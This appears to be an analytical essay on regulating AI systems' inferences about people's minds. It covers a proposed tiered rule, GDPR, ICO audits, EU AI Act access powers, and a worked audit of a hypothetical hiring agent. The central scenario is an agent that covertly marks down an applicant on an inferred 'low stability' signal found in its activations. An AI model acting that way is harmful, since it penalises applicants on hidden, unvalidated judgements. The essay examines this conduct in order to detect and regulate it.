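The most detailed proposal for such a rule is Horiuchi's, which is limited to conclusions about people's minds. Its trigger has three parts:

- Software produces or materially shapes a representation, such as a score, a label, a ranking or a list of numbers.
- Someone presents the representation, or the system treats it in practice, as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
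- Someone could reasonably link it to an identifiable person.

A regulator can prove the second part from the system's design, documentation, instructions or actual use, so a company can't avoid the rule by calling a stability score "engagement". But a variable doesn't qualify merely because it correlates with a mental characteristic. An agent that marks down an employment gap without inferring a mental characteristic from it is outside the trigger. So is a model that could judge temperament but that nobody has set up or used to do so.

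Once the trigger applies, duties build up in stages. Setting up a system to draw out revealing answers creates duties even before the system produces a conclusion. Storing or passing on a conclusion adds others, such as providing access and correction, and acting on it adds more.

Seven questions, asked in a fixed order, determine how strict the duties are:

1. Does the trigger apply? If not, the procedure ends.
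2. Does the system use its conclusions to intervene on the person in a continuous loop without valid consent, in a way that could materially override or redirect what they do?
3. Is the inference, or the way the company obtains or uses it, hidden from the person?
4. Does it feed into a major decision, for example about a job, credit or health care?
5. Would refusal cost the person something important, with no equivalent alternative?
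6. Is there a reason for extra safeguards, such as an invasive device, continuous monitoring or the person's age or ill health?
7. Could the system foreseeably make a serious intervention error that is hard to reverse?

A "yes" to question 2 leads to a presumptive ban. Otherwise, a "yes" to question 4, 5 or 7 puts the practice in Tier 3, a "yes" only to question 6 puts it in Tier 2, and everything else is in Tier 1. In Tier 1, a company must explain what it measures and how uncertain the result is, and let people stop the inference and delete the data. Tier 2 adds evidence of validity, tests on different groups and renewable permission. Tier 3 requires validation for the actual use, independent review and a way to contest the result. An employer must also offer an equivalent route without the inference where feasible.

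A second presumptive ban applies when an inference meets three conditions. It must be hidden (question 3) or hard to refuse (question 5), it must concern a "core attribute", and it must either feed into a major decision or help someone manipulate the person by exploiting a weakness. Core attributes include mental health, political or religious commitment, and personality judgements that reveal a vulnerability, but not every estimate of personality. Anyone who wants an exception must prove, among other things, that it is necessary and that no less restrictive means exists.

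System (c) clearly meets the trigger, because the prompt asks for a stability rating and the employer links the answer to an applicant. The rating affects a hiring decision, so the system belongs at least in Tier 3. Whether it is banned depends on whether emotional stability is a core attribute, which Horiuchi's definition leaves open. A low score arguably reveals a vulnerability. If so, using the rating secretly would be presumptively banned. Using it openly might be too, unless applicants who refused the rating could be considered in some other way.

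The outcome for system (d) depends almost entirely on question 1, because only the way the agent worked could bring it within the trigger, and the employer cannot check how it worked. If the agent drew no conclusion about stability, or drew one and ignored it, the employer has no duties under this procedure. If the agent acted on such a conclusion, the inference was hidden and affected a major decision, so the practice is in Tier 3 or presumptively banned.

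No one has tested the procedure in practice, and Horiuchi accepts that evidence might eventually support two or four tiers. A legislature would also need to broaden the trigger, or write separate rules, to cover inferences about pregnancy, ethnicity or age. Horiuchi prefers a direct rule on the harmful activity wherever legislators can define that activity and make someone responsible for the evidence. Hiring fits this description well, which suggests using the trigger to supplement hiring rules, mainly before a decision and when one company passes scores to another.

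### What regulators can already demand

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any "systematic and extensive evaluation of personal aspects" by automated means that leads to significant decisions. In it, the employer must describe the processing, assess its necessity and risks, and plan safeguards. Applicants have their own right of access, and data protection authorities can demand the information they need from the employer and from companies that process data on its behalf, often including a developer that runs the model for the employer. But the GDPR doesn't mention activations, and a developer could argue that a duty to hand over information does not oblige it to run new experiments.

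The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, has already examined inferences about job applicants under a similar version of the GDPR. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes audits between August 2023 and May 2024 in which the ICO read design documents and system specifications and interviewed technical staff. It found that several suppliers had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check their tools for bias. Applicants often didn't know about this. The ICO treated the guesses as sensitive data, found them too inaccurate for the purpose and told the suppliers to collect accurate information lawfully instead. Another supplier used such guesses to let recruiters filter candidates by gender and ethnicity.

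The audits worked without access to a model's internals because the suppliers had made these inferences deliberately and stored the results. The audits were also voluntary, and the suppliers accepted 97% of the 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO excluded generative AI, so the audits did not test whether the same methods would find an inference in an agent like (d). A later ICO report, from March 2026, still found gaps in employers' safeguards, risk assessments and transparency, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

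The AI Act gives national authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if other tests have failed or proved insufficient. Source code is of limited use for system (d) because it shows how the software runs the model, while the evidence about an applicant is in the weights and activations, which the article does not mention. It may be more helpful that the EU's general product rules let authorities obtain products under a cover identity, which the AI Act allows them to do remotely. An authority could therefore run a matched-pair test without warning the supplier.

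The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers when one company develops both the model and the system built on it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments to the AI Act, the office can order companies to give access to a system, explain it and preserve data, and it can enter their premises and question staff. A company that refuses to submit to investigation risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

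The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, contains the wording that best fits an intervention on activations. Under it, access may include a model's weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which would allow an investigator to use probes, steering and removal. The Commission can also ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the investigators do.

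However, these rules apply only when the AI Office evaluates a general-purpose model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it may do so only to check the developer's compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A complaint about one employer's shortlist fits neither ground unless it points to a wider risk. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The article refers to information, so it is unclear whether an authority could use it to have someone alter the model's activations.

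California relies more on what businesses write down. Regulations by its privacy agency, reproduced in CPPA (2026), require a risk assessment for automated technology used in significant decisions such as hiring. The business must record the technology's logic ("including any assumptions or limitations"), its output, and how the output will affect the decision. It must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change. A supplier that trained its tool on personal information must give the employer all the facts it has that the employer needs for the assessment. Businesses must report to the agency by April 2028 on assessments done in 2026 and 2027, including how many they carried out.

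An employer using system (d) could complete all of this honestly without mentioning emotional stability, because neither the employer nor the supplier has looked for it. A checkable rule would therefore have to require a test as well as a description. For hiring agents, the rule could require a matched-pair test before use and after each model change, with the test letters and results kept on file.

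### An audit of system (d)

Suppose an employer interviews only the top five applicants, and the applicant whom system (d) ranked ninth complains in 2028, when the AI Act's duties for hiring systems are in force. Suppose also that a law modelled on the approach above forbids employers from using an inferred mental characteristic against an applicant unless they have validated it for the job.

The authority first tells the employer to preserve the agent's logs and asks for the request, the standing instructions, the notes, the search results and the exact version of the model. If the instructions specified "resilient" candidates, or a note included "may struggle under pressure", the authority would have its initial proof and could skip the experiments. In this case, it finds only the remark "gap explained as a difficult time".

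The authority then runs the matched-pair test described earlier and gets the same counts. The agent rejects only the version with "a difficult time" in 60 pairs and only the neutral version in 30. With the control letters about a brother's difficult time, the counts are 33 and 31, about what chance would produce. Other descriptions of the applicant's own difficulties have effects similar to the original phrase. The agent is evidently reacting to something about the applicant, which could be temperament but could also be health or expected absences.

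To go further, the authority needs access to the model. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the authority's experts can download the same version and test it. If one company built both the model and the agent, the AI Office handles the case and can order access. If the agent's supplier uses another company's closed model, the authority asks the AI Office for information and will probably need the model developer's cooperation to run the experiment.

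Suppose that the developer cooperates. Experts appointed by the authority find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the model's own judgements of low stability. They choose it using separate letters and write down the test before seeing the complainant's results. They then run the agent 200 times on the complainant's application in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Times shortlisted, out of 200 |
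|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 44 (22%) |
| Stability signal removed | 96 (48%) |
| Random direction removed | 46 (23%) |

Removing the signal raises the applicant's chance of an interview by 26 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. When the experts repeat the matched-pair test with the signal removed, the difference between the two counts falls from 30 to 4, so most of the phrase's effect seems to depend on this signal.

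The authority could reasonably find that the agent probably used an inference about stability, though it cannot rule out that the signal partly represents something related, such as reliability. It also cannot conclude that the applicant would have got the interview, because the agent shortlisted them in fewer than half of the runs even without the signal. A suitable remedy would be a fresh assessment by a person who hasn't seen the ranking, and an order to correct and retest the agent.

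### Who has to prove what?

The two tests might have disagreed. If the matched pairs had shown an effect but removing the signal had changed nothing, the experts might have found the wrong direction, or the model might represent stability in several ways. The developer shouldn't be able to rely on such a result unless adding the same signal lowers applicants' ranks, which would show that the direction can affect the decision. If removing the signal had shown an effect but the matched pairs had not, the authority should be cautious, because such interventions can change other attributes by accident, as Holmov and colleagues found.

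A checkable rule has to settle who loses when the evidence remains unclear. If the authority always bears the burden of proof, a developer benefits from refusing access. But if the employer always bears it, every rejected applicant could demand proof that no inference was made, which may be impossible to give. Horiuchi puts the burden on anyone seeking an exception to a ban, but for the trigger itself mainly specifies which records to keep and who is responsible for them.

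EU discrimination law offers a middle course. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989, 109/88), the Court of Justice applied this idea to a Danish company whose pay supplements were so opaque that employees couldn't tell how it had calculated them. Women's average pay was lower than men's, and the Court held that the employer had to prove its system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012, C-415/10), a rejected applicant wanted to know whom the employer had hired instead. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to give her any.

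An inference rule could similarly require the authority to show a clear effect in matched pairs, with controls for the wording, and then require the companies to offer another explanation and evidence for it. The developer should have the duty to produce evidence from inside the model, because the employer usually has no access to it. If the developer refused a reasonable test, the authority could presume against the developer, and the employer could recover its losses under their contract. Emotional stability isn't a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law, so legislators would have to create this presumption. It is easier to justify for ordering a new assessment than for imposing a large fine, because companies facing a large fine can expect the authority to prove its case.

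### Rules that avoid looking inside

Alternatively, a rule could make employers justify the outcome, whatever the agent inferred. The employer would set out its criteria in advance, and a person would apply them to a sample of applications. If the person ranked an applicant fourth and the agent ranked them ninth, the employer would have to explain the difference or correct the ranking. This would also work for the regression in system (b). It would work less well with criteria such as "good team fit", which let judgements about temperament back in. It would hardly work at all for the shopping assistant in (f), because there is no correct list of face creams to compare its suggestions with.

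The law could also presume that a tool inferred an attribute when its results correlate with that attribute. Many suppliers in the ICO's audits used the "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose that, after the decision, 400 applicants fill in a stability questionnaire that only the auditor sees. If the agent shortlisted 40 of the 200 more stable applicants (20%) and 24 of the other 200 (12%), the ratio is 12/20 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer would then have to show that something else, such as relevant experience, explains the gap.

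This test needs no access to the model, but it depends on applicants being willing to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. An employer could also be held responsible for an inference its agent never made, because penalising employment gaps may produce the same pattern. A legislature that cares mainly about who gets the jobs might accept that. It should then call the rule a limit on unequal outcomes, so that a breach doesn't imply that the agent judged anyone's character.

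Companies could instead show people what their systems have inferred about them. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's apparent inferences about its user next to the conversation, each with a confidence percentage. Users could change an attribute and see a new answer. In a study with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, participants valued seeing this information, and it helped them notice biased answers. But the dashboard relied on probes that, as Garg showed, predicted users' attributes no better than word counts did. A law requiring companies to display inferences would need better evidence that the display reflects what the model uses.

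A duty to disclose stored memories would be simpler to check, and some chatbots already let users read and delete them. But Monteiro and colleagues point out that a memory records what someone said, whereas an inference goes beyond it. Some participants in their study wanted to correct or remove inferences. Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it, so a single "delete" button would not serve both groups.

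Disclosure to users does little for job applicants, because the user of system (d) is the employer, and a dashboard about the user would show what the agent had inferred about the recruiter. Disclosure is better suited to the shopping assistant (f). If the assistant told its user that it had left out creams with retinol because she might be pregnant, she could correct it or ask it to stop making such guesses. She might not want that message on a screen she shares with her family, so she would need control over when it appears.
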